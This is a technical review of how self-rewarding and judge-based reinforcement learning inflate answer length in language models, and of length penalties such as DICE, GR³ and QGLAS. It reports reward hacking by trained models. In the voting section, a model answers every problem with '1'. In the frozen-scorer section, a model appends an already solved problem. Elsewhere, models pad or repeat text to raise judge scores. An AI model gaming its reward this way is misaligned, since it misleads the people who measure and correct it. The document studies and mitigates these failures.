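Length can track quality for part of a training run and then stop doing so, even if the judge doesn't change. For example, a judge might always pick the longer answer from pairs that all differ equally in quality. Early in training, answers leave things out and the longer one is better in 70% of pairs, so $\nu$ is 0.2 and training on length raises quality. Later, answers cover everything important and the longer one is better in only 40% of pairs, so $\nu$ is −0.1 and training on length makes the policy worse.

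### A self-judge that failed without much length growth

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with 12 different judges. One judge, Qwen3 8B, was a self-judge for the policy of the same size. Three frontier models scored the trained models on hard HealthBench conversations and provided the reference grades for measuring each judge's accuracy.

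| Judge during training | Judge's F1 | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge halved the 8B policy's score, while training with Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model with the same F1, more than doubled it. Responses grew little or slowly in the failed runs, so a drift toward long answers probably did not cause the failure. Self-preference doesn't explain it either, because the Qwen3 8B judge also harmed the two policies that were not judging themselves. Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause.

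Ye and colleagues had better results with Qwen3 8B. Their self-graded version scored 0.354, but this is not comparable with the scores in the table because they tested it on all 1,000 hard conversations, where Plesner and colleagues used 100, and used the lenient Qwen3 32B as the test judge. During training, Ye and colleagues' judge checked one criterion at a time and changed along with the policy, while Plesner and colleagues' judge checked up to three criteria at once. Checking several criteria at once is not enough on its own to explain the failure, because Gemma also checked three at once without causing a collapse.

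### Length growth with external judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI provide the most detailed measurements of length growth in rubric training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as an external judge. A panel of three frontier models checked the results.

Answers still grew longer with the stricter judge, GPT-OSS-120B, but by less. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B, while science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required fact, or stayed on topic without making the required claim. By the end of GPT-4o-mini's medical run, all three panel models rejected 65% of the criteria it had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share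 stayed between 15% and 21%. A small model that grades itself may grade more like GPT-4o-mini, though these runs did not test this.

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria that answers met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Across eight saved copies of the model compared on the same prompts, the correlation with length was 0.525 for presence criteria and −0.005 for absence criteria. Length and presence scores both rose during training, so some correlation would appear even if neither affected the other. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational, but it fits the incentive in the rubrics, which reward adding content much more than avoiding faults.

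When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel also rated answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
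| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The instructions for this second comparison may have made the reversal larger. Judges had to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Some of the decline therefore reflects the instructions' preference for brevity, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to explain this way. Longer answers contained more factual claims, and so more false ones. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how well an answer met the presence criteria (−0.008), which suggests that the additional errors came mainly from making more claims.

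On HealthBench conversations, the same model's answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely those answers become under the policy when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. A self-rewarding loop could use this signal to detect when its judge has become too generous, but not to detect padding that the rubric fails to penalize.

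### Whether length causes the decline

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether shorter answers would undo the damage. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as an external judge. On HealthBench, they measured "coverage", the usual score on each conversation's own rubric, and "appropriateness", the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

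| Qwen3 4B | Length (characters) | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | about 12,000 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, half the token limit | about 7,000 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | – | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Same criteria in groups | – | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

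The two approximate lengths come from the paper's statements that trained answers were four times as long as untrained ones and that the lower limit shortened them by 42%. The cut made no clear difference to appropriateness, and the researchers conclude that length is "the vehicle, not the cause."

That conclusion is slightly too strong. The experiment shows that cutting answers from about 12,000 to 7,000 characters doesn't help, but 7,000 is still more than twice the original length. The first 4,000 extra characters could have caused most of the harm. Some of the physicians' criteria also penalize length directly. One of the two criteria for the prompt "My baby has a fever" requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text, and the trained model's 10,900-character reply failed both.

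The ProRubric result is better evidence that length is not the whole problem. Its answers were longer than the shortened ones but scored almost 10 points higher on appropriateness, so the content of the extra text must matter too.

The researchers blame summing points across separate criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easier items. Before any training, they edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point.

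ProRubric puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If criterion $i$ belongs to group $k$, with total weight $w_k$, and the policy meets each criterion independently with probability $p_j$, then the benefit of improving at criterion $i$ is proportional to

$$
w_k \prod_{j \in k,\, j \ne i} p_j
$$

Suppose a group contains the decision to seek emergency care, the likely cause and a reminder to drink fluids, each worth one point. The policy gets the decision right 20% of the time and the cause 50% of the time. If points add up separately, always including the reminder adds a full point. If the group earns credit only when all three parts are right, always including the reminder adds 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 points on average. ProRubric also gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

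Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness. Giving one overall score for the whole checklist recovered slightly more, so the gain comes from no longer rewarding each item separately, not from the all-or-nothing rule. But every reinforcement-learning variant in the table scored at least 17 points below the untrained model. The researchers attribute ProRubric's remaining shortfall to added material, which still earns reward when it completes another group. Length growth is therefore probably only one cause of the decline.

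Mahmoud and colleagues instead attribute the problem to faults that rubrics leave out, though both explanations can be true. ProRubric's cancelling conditions fill some of those gaps, and removing the conditions lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference that could be due to chance. In science, regrouping the original criteria and rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5.

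The effect also depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative writing. Judges without a rubric sometimes disagreed. For medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. For science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%.

These findings complicate the favorable result for Qwen3 32B. Its rise from 0.147 to 0.500 was in coverage, which also improved here while appropriateness fell by half. Appropriateness may not have fallen in that experiment, because it trained on HealthBench's own rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding faults. Motwani and colleagues' results also show that training with a self-judge does not always lead to this decline. They trained and tested Qwen3 4B on the part of HealthBench with physician-agreed criteria and reported an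 improvement of 25.4%, compared with 7.5% for a conventional rubric reward.

### Answers that drift to the token cap

Plesner and colleagues saw response length drift most strongly toward a cap in training runs on PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions. All of these runs used external judges. Average length rose from about 1,900 tokens for legal questions and 2,400 for financial ones to about 4,900, just under the 5,000-token cap. By the end of training, the cap cut off between 35% and 96% of responses, depending on the run.

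Qwen3 8B's score on the mixed set of financial questions still rose, from 0.23 to between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the judge. But the test used the same kind of rubric as the training, so better coverage could explain the gain whether or not the answers were too long. Plesner and colleagues say that their observations do not distinguish useful elaboration from verbosity.

The length cap may have hurt some models. In the financial run with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the share of truncated responses rose from 9% to 96%, and the final score was 0.38, compared with 0.45 or 0.46 for most other judges. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the most accurate judges, so inaccurate grading does not obviously explain the low score. If the policy learned to write answers that were cut off before their conclusions, an accurate judge would not have been enough to prevent the loss.

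A poor judge can also make responses shorter. Training Qwen3 1.7B on HealthBench with grades from LFM2 24B, the least accurate of the 12 judges, cut the average response from 808 tokens to about one.

### Self-grading and length limits at AI developers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, introduced a related reward with its Kimi K2 model in 2025. Ye and colleagues describe this "Self-Critique Rubric Reward" as comparing pairs of answers against a limited set of criteria. An advantage of a short general list over a separate checklist for every prompt is that a single brevity criterion can apply to every comparison. Without a brevity criterion, pairwise grading could keep rewarding added length after a checklist would have stopped, because it has no maximum score and the more complete of two answers can always win.

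Some developers also consider length when they test or reward models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, citing OpenAI's 2026 work, reports that frontier evaluations on HealthBench now penalize longer answers, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 0.500 that Ye and colleagues reported. Plesner and colleagues cite 2026 technical reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi when listing qualities besides correctness that a developer might reward in training, including the length of the answer or of the reasoning before it.

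## Self-reward on problems with checkable answers

Math and programming problems allow a cleaner test of self-reward than everyday requests. During training, the model scores its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Afterward, researchers compare its final answers with the known solutions or run its code, so a judge's length bias cannot affect the measurement.

Length can still affect measured accuracy in one way. The grading program has to find the final result, which models usually put in a marked box, and a model that reaches the token limit first never writes the box. Shorter answers can therefore score higher without better reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained Qwen2.5 3B to be more confident in its own answers, a method explained below. They then sorted its answers to MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by correctness and format:

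| Training steps | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A grader that requires the right format would report 28 more correct answers after 20 steps, although the total had hardly changed. (The paper gives the last total as 235, apparently because it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

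### Agreement with the majority

The simplest self-reward is a vote in which the model answers each problem many times, and an answer earns 1 if its result matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), with 32 answers per problem. On two of their three training sets, accuracy on other competition problems roughly doubled, about as much as with training on correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with "1" and a few random tokens, which earned the full reward because its answers all agreed.

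He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why voting tends to reinforce whatever the model already prefers. If a share $p$ of the answers reaches the majority result, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the best possible policy for that reward raises the share to

$$
p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}
$$

With $\beta = 1$, three such updates raise a 40% share to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether the majority answer is right or wrong. Real training steps raise it by less. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward instead of a vote, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model just became more confident.

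The same derivation suggests that voting should have little direct effect on length. The update multiplies the probability of every answer that reaches the majority result by the same factor, so a padded solution gains no more than a brief one. Average length changes only if answers with that result tend to be longer or shorter than the rest. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B with voting in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, answers barely grew, which fits this prediction.

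Length can still raise the reward indirectly if longer reasoning leads more answers to the same mistake. For example, if the number of answers sharing a wrong result rises from five in ten to seven, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but at most three answers can now be correct. The length effects of the GRPO loss, described earlier, also remain.

Voting can reward a wrong answer without any obvious change in the reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows this in Qwen2.5 3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with voting as the reward. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. All its other answers to the question also ended in 0, so it received the full reward. Someone tracking only length could easily miss this kind of failure.

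### Confidence in each token

A confidence reward needs no vote, because it uses the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes. Zhao and colleagues call their version Intuitor. It rewards "self-certainty", defined for an answer of $T$ tokens as

$$
C(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)
$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. The score is high when the model strongly favors a few possible next tokens.

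How such a reward affects length depends on how it combines the tokens. Multiplying their probabilities favors short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.13 for 200. Averaging removes this penalty, but it lets a model raise its score by adding tokens with above-average certainty. If a 300-token answer has an average certainty of 50, adding 300 tokens with an average of 60 raises the score to 55, even if they contribute nothing to the answer. Repetition can raise the average this way because a model can easily predict text it has already written.

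Average confidence also rises if the policy drops the tokens it is least sure of. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, became less frequent by more than a third in Qwen3 1.7B's answers over 80 steps. Answers became shorter in their experiments, and in some runs length suddenly collapsed. They argue that the early cuts help an indecisive model finish, while later ones make it settle on its first idea too soon. The word counts fit this explanation but do not prove it.

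| Confidence reward | Effect on length | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities (He and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues) | Sharp fall | Collapse |
| Average log-probability (He and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues) | Growth, partly through repetition | Decline |
| Low average entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token (He and colleagues) | Growth through repetition | Early gain, then decline |
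| Self-certainty, Qwen2.5 3B (Zhao and colleagues) | Growth | Gain |

Average log-probability was one of the rewards that led to repetition in a comparison by He and colleagues, although they suggest that averaging would probably fix the bias toward short answers. All five self-rewards they tested, including voting, first raised accuracy and later lowered it. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

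Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty with voting and with training on correct answers. All three runs used math problems, and LiveCodeBench measured how well the training carried over to programming.

| Qwen2.5 3B | Answer length | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | Grew | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | Little change | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
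| Self-certainty | Grew most | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

The model trained with self-certainty wrote the longest answers but scored no better on math than the one trained with voting. Much of the added length was therefore probably unnecessary for math. The self-certainty model did best on programming problems, where it often reasoned in words before writing code. That extra text may well have helped, although the comparison does not isolate its effect.

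### Frozen and updating scorers

The self-certainty run in the table used the current policy as its own scorer. Zhao and colleagues also tried using a frozen copy of the starting model as the scorer. In that run, the policy learned around the 100th update to append a second problem that it had already solved. This raised its average certainty score, but response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable with the updating scorer, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a reward that changes along with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation.

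Later results show that self-certainty does not always track accuracy. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on Qwen3 1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. In one seemingly careful answer, the model repeatedly listed and checked a number's divisors but left out 142, which it had calculated earlier. Its self-certainty on that problem was 101.6, up from 93.7 at its most accurate checkpoint.

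An alternative, SIF, sorts an answer's tokens by certainty and compares ten sections of the ranking with the same sections of other answers. An answer beats another if its tokens are more certain in at least eight sections, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. The final Qwen3 1.7B model trained with SIF averaged 45.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for Intuitor's best checkpoint.

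This rule reduces the influence of a few very confident passages, but it does not rule out padding. If an answer doubled in length by adding tokens that were all more certain than the original ones, it would beat the original in nine sections out of ten, all but the least certain. SIF also excludes answers that are too short to compare. When Lu, Yang and colleagues added only this exclusion to Intuitor, with a minimum of 550 tokens, final accuracy rose from 62.7% to 65.2%, while SIF reached 72.7%. Most of SIF's gain over Intuitor therefore came from something other than excluding short answers.

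Freezing had the opposite effect with voting. Shafayat and colleagues used the starting model's majority answers as fixed labels, and training became more stable with no loss of accuracy. The two findings are compatible because the researchers froze different things. A frozen scorer can still give a high score to new text, including an appended problem, whereas only one answer per problem matches a frozen label, so answering "1" every time no longer works. Wrong labels stay wrong, but they do not become easier to match as the policy changes.

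Shafayat and colleagues also avoided the collapse, at least for three passes through the data, by training on the easiest third of DAPO. Agreement on those problems quickly reached about 90%, which left little reward to gain by exploiting the vote. Other methods compare the model's answers across reworded versions of a question or take labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that agreement still gives no independent guarantee of correctness.

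### Judging one step at a time

A third approach brings back the judge but has it compare single steps of a solution. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The best candidate continues the solution, and DPO trains the model to prefer it over the worst. The loop needs some outside help to start, since OpenAI's o1 and a reward model trained on labeled reasoning steps supplied the first grading examples.

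Over three rounds of DPO, step-level self-rewarding raised Qwen2.5-Math 72B's average score on six benchmarks from 55.9% to 60.6%, while ordinary self-rewarding lowered it from 57.1% to 55.8%. Most of the step-level gain came from two tests with only 30 and 40 problems. The two methods differed much less on the other four benchmarks, where the step-level average rose from 69.3% to 70.6% and the ordinary one from 69.6% to 69.8%.

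The length results are more striking. On MATH, the larger set from which MATH500 comes, steps became 58% longer, but solutions needed fewer of them:

| Qwen2.5-Math 72B on MATH | After the grading examples | After three rounds of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per solution | 8.41 | 5.54 |
| Average step length | 61.0 | 96.6 |
| Steps × step length | 513 | 535 |
| Accuracy | 75.6% | 76.6% |

A judge may pick a longer step because it gets further toward the solution or because the judge is biased toward length. In the first case, fewer steps remain, so total length need not grow. The nearly constant total suggests that this happened here, and that the model mostly divided the same work into larger steps. If the judge had rewarded padding within steps, whole solutions would probably have grown longer. Ruling out length bias would still require a test with padded steps.

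### How much reasoning is useful

Researchers can separate useful reasoning from excess by training otherwise identical models to write at different lengths and comparing their accuracy. Nohara and colleagues did this for three models in mathematics, and for one of them in programming as well, rewarding correct answers. In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. Penalizing length did not always improve accuracy, however. For Qwen3 1.7B, the run without a length penalty matched or slightly beat the best run with one.

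Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common result kept getting more accurate as answers grew past the best length, even where the average answer did not. With longer reasoning, the model favored the right result on more problems, but its individual answers varied more. The extra length is therefore wasteful for a user who asks once, but it can help a system that samples many answers and picks the most common result.

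In majority-vote training, the average reward is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. On MATH500, agreement for Qwen3 1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was highest near the length with the best accuracy, so this training might push them toward a useful length. For Qwen3 4B, agreement fell steadily as answers got longer, so the training could make its answers too short. These are predictions, since no model in the study trained on its own votes.

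### From checkable to open-ended answers

Voting is hard to apply to everyday requests because two good explanations or stories rarely end in the same short result. Confidence rewards apply to any text, and Zhao and colleagues tested their math-trained models on AlpacaEval. With self-certainty as the reward, the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2.5 14B rose from 8.5% to 20.6%. Training on correct math answers also raised it, to 17.5%, so most of the gain probably came from a base model learning to follow chat prompts. Llama 3.2 3B, which was already instruction-tuned, rose only from 11.1% to 12.4%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues likewise found little benefit for instruction-tuned models, the usual starting point for a self-rewarding loop on open-ended requests.

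Padding can also raise reward more directly in open-ended training, because a judge scores the whole text while a vote depends only on the final result. Answers got shorter in some confidence runs, so self-reward does not have to cause length growth, but a judge that rewards coverage creates a stronger incentive to write more than a vote does.

Failure is also easier to detect in mathematics. If a model answers every problem with "1", its accuracy collapses, but a model that pads its explanations may keep winning comparisons. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to identify when to stop training, near peak performance. Open-ended requests have no answer key, but the short-answer and coverage tests described earlier could serve a similar purpose.

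## Length penalties and what they change besides length

A length penalty lowers the reward for longer answers, which reduces the incentive to pad. Developers can apply it when choosing training pairs, in the loss, or in the reward that reinforcement learning maximizes. *Meta-Rewarding*, for example, uses a tier rule to choose pairs. A strong enough penalty will nearly always shorten answers. It is harder to tell whether the penalty removes padding or useful content, and whether it changes anything besides length.

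### Balancing the training pairs

DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, scores answers with $s(y)$, the quantity from the DPO formula. Because this score favors long answers, DICE subtracts a charge for every character:

$$
\text{score} = \beta\, s(y) - \alpha\,|y|
$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair. Each round uses random search to find the $\alpha$ that brings the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. In the first round, $\alpha = 0.023$ reduced the gap from 1,031 characters to −21.

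DICE took its reward from the model itself, although both starting models had already gone through DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Over two rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr 7B and from 18.20% to 27.55% for Llama 3 8B. When the same models graded answers with a judge prompt instead, the rates reached only 14.14% and 21.80%. The judge-prompt runs had no length penalty, so the comparison does not show how much of DICE's advantage came from the penalty.

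To isolate the length penalty's effect, the researchers ran Zephyr's first round of training with no penalty, the tuned penalty and twice the tuned penalty. They used either the model's own pairs alone or an equal mix of those and UltraFeedback pairs.

| Penalty | Training pairs | Length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Own | 2,570 | 15.37% | 13.32% |
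| Tuned | Own | 2,109 | 19.31% | 18.88% |
| Doubled | Own | 876 | 9.08% | 14.40% |
| None | Mixed | 2,600 | 19.08% | 15.92% |
| Tuned | Mixed | 1,848 | 17.67% | 19.03% |
| Doubled | Mixed | 1,185 | 10.80% | 14.91% |

With the model's own pairs, the tuned penalty shortened answers by 18% and still raised the ordinary win rate by 4 points. GPT-4 judges tend to favor longer answers, so cutting padding would not normally raise that rate. The penalty probably also improved the pairs, because differences in length decided fewer of them. Doubling the penalty lowered the length-controlled win rate by more than 4 points in both settings, most likely because the shorter answers had lost useful content.

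Setting the average length gap to zero can penalize length by more than the judge's bias. In the statistical model described earlier, a judge adds $b$ to an answer's score for each standard deviation of length. If length and quality have a correlation of $r$ within a group of answers, the gap disappears only when the penalty equals $b + r$. With $b = 0.3$ and $r = 0.3$, the penalty has to be 0.6, twice the judge's bias. A policy trained on balanced pairs can still learn to write better answers of a given length, but it can't learn from them that longer answers are often better. The researchers defend the target by noting that the pairs in UltraFeedback have almost no average length gap either.

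### A length margin inside the loss

Length-regularized DPO, which Park, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, leaves the pairs as they are and adds the difference in length to the loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,(T_w - T_l)\big)\Big]
$$

As before, $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens. When the chosen answer is longer, the new term is positive, so the loss is already low and the pair has less influence on training. With $\alpha = 0.02$, a pair starts with a weight of $0.12\beta$ if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and $0.88\beta$ if it is 100 tokens shorter. This is like ordinary DPO with $\alpha$ subtracted from the reward for each token.

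Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, used this loss in a loop of three rounds. They trained OpenChat 3.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and labeled the pairs with an external reward model, Starling-RM-34B. They applied the penalty only in rounds 2 and 3, with $\alpha = 0.02$.

| OpenChat 3.5 | Length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
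|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | About 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

The penalty lowered ordinary win rate by 7 points but improved every other score in the table. Much of the extra length in the unpenalized answers was padding, since they contained meaningless repetition. A single round of DPO without a penalty scored 22.1% on Arena-Hard, slightly more than either three-round model, so the later rounds did not improve results on every test.

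The length penalty may have reduced the model's math performance. Its GSM8K score was 73.69% after round 1, fell to 66.41% in round 2, when the penalty started, and ended at 65.81%. But round 2 was also the first to train on the model's own answers, and Liu and colleagues do not report GSM8K scores for the run without a penalty, so either change could have caused the decline. They also acknowledge that length and verbosity are different, and suggest replacing the length term with a reward model trained to recognize verbosity.

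### Subtracting and multiplying penalties in reinforcement learning

The simplest penalty in reinforcement learning subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that this gives the policy a way to earn reward without answering well, because a bad answer gains as much from being shortened as a good one. In their comparison, subtractive penalties of every strength they tried quickly shortened answers and lowered the task reward. Their alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), divides the reward by a number that grows with length:

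$$
\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}
$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group. Suppose the average is 300 tokens, $\alpha$ is 0.33 (the value they used) and the policy cuts an answer from 450 tokens to 150. The penalized reward rises by 0.15 if $R$ is 0.8, but by only 0.04 if $R$ is 0.2. With a subtractive penalty, the same cut would raise both rewards equally.

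$\alpha$ is set to give the strongest penalty under which an answer with average length and the group's top reward still scores at or above the group's average. This condition must hold in at least 99.9% of cases in a short trial at the start of training.

For chat training, they used Skywork-Reward-V2, an external reward model with 8 billion parameters:

| | Arena-Hard score | Length (tokens) | AlpacaEval score | Length (tokens) |
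|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3 8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Quality held up on both measures, and the 8B model improved without writing more. Results on problems with known answers support the same conclusion. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on math with GR³ solved 60.1% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 57.1% with ordinary GRPO, and used 28% fewer tokens. In a separate programming run, GR³ scored 0.8 points lower than GRPO on LiveCodeBench with 32% fewer tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the reward on the steps that matter.

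Even with a multiplicative penalty, length alone decides which answers GRPO reinforces if a judge gives every answer in a group the same score above zero, just as it does with subtraction. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every answer has the top reward, but a judge that gives nearly everything a 4 would still produce many tied groups. GR³ also compares each answer with others in its group, so it sets no limit on how long answers can become if they all grow together.

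### Keeping length from reversing a preference

GR³ rescales rewards by length before GRPO calculates each answer's advantage, which can change which answer training favors. Suppose one answer has a reward of 0.62 and 400 tokens, and another has 0.58 and 200 tokens. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the rescaled rewards are 0.43 and 0.48, so training now makes the higher-scoring answer less likely. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, applied GR³ to stored groups of answers and found that it reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages. When they reduced the same rewards to pass or fail, it reversed only 0.30%. Graded scores are often close together, so a small adjustment for length can change their order.

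Their own method, QGLAS, calculates the advantage $A_i$ from the original reward and adds a bonus afterward:

$$
\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda\, h_i
$$

Only answers with a positive advantage can receive the bonus, so it never changes the sign of an advantage. Among those answers, $h_i$ rises from 0 toward 1 as an answer's length falls further below the group's average. The strength $\lambda$ is greater when their rewards are close together, so brevity matters most in that case.

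Weng and colleagues compared the methods at settings that shortened responses by about a third. The scores are averages over instruction following, difficult requests and creative writing, and the lengths include the model's reasoning.

| | Qwen3 4B score | Length (tokens) | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.46 | 3,792 | 42.95 | 6,571 |
| No length control | 32.04 | 4,207 | 60.30 | 7,199 |
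| GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 55.14 | 4,780 |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 60.03 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept 102.0% and 98.4% of the gain from training, while GR³ kept 75.5% and 70.2%. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found no loss with GR³. But they used Qwen3 without its reasoning mode, so their penalty could only shorten the visible answer. A penalty that also shortens reasoning may do more harm.

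GLM-4.7-Flash's instruction-following score fell from 53.00 to 40.11 with no length control and to 39.00 with QGLAS, a decline that is not visible in the averages. Higher creative writing scores offset part of the small losses that QGLAS caused elsewhere.

These experiments also used Skywork-Reward-V2. In a self-rewarding loop, QGLAS would preserve the judge's preferences whether or not they reflect quality. If length bias puts a padded answer above the group average, the method still reinforces that answer. When only one answer scores above average, there is no shorter favored answer to receive a bonus, so length has no effect.

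### A penalty that prevented a collapse

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) used a length penalty with a self-judge in *SCOPE*. They trained two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes tasks based on Wikipedia documents and a solver that searches for information and answers the tasks. A third, frozen copy reads the source document, writes a rubric and grades the answers. They multiplied the rubric score by a factor that depends on the answer's length. The factor is 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens, then follows a cosine curve down to 0.525 at 1,536 tokens and 0.05 at 2,048, and stays at 0.05 for longer answers.

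Qwen3 8B's average on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 43.1 over three rounds with the penalty and fell to 32.8 without it. The two runs had similar scores for the first two rounds and diverged only in the third. Without the penalty, the solver shortened its reasoning, which left more room for the visible answer, and training eventually collapsed. Total length can therefore hide growth in the visible answer, as it may have in Ye and colleagues' run with Qwen3 32B.

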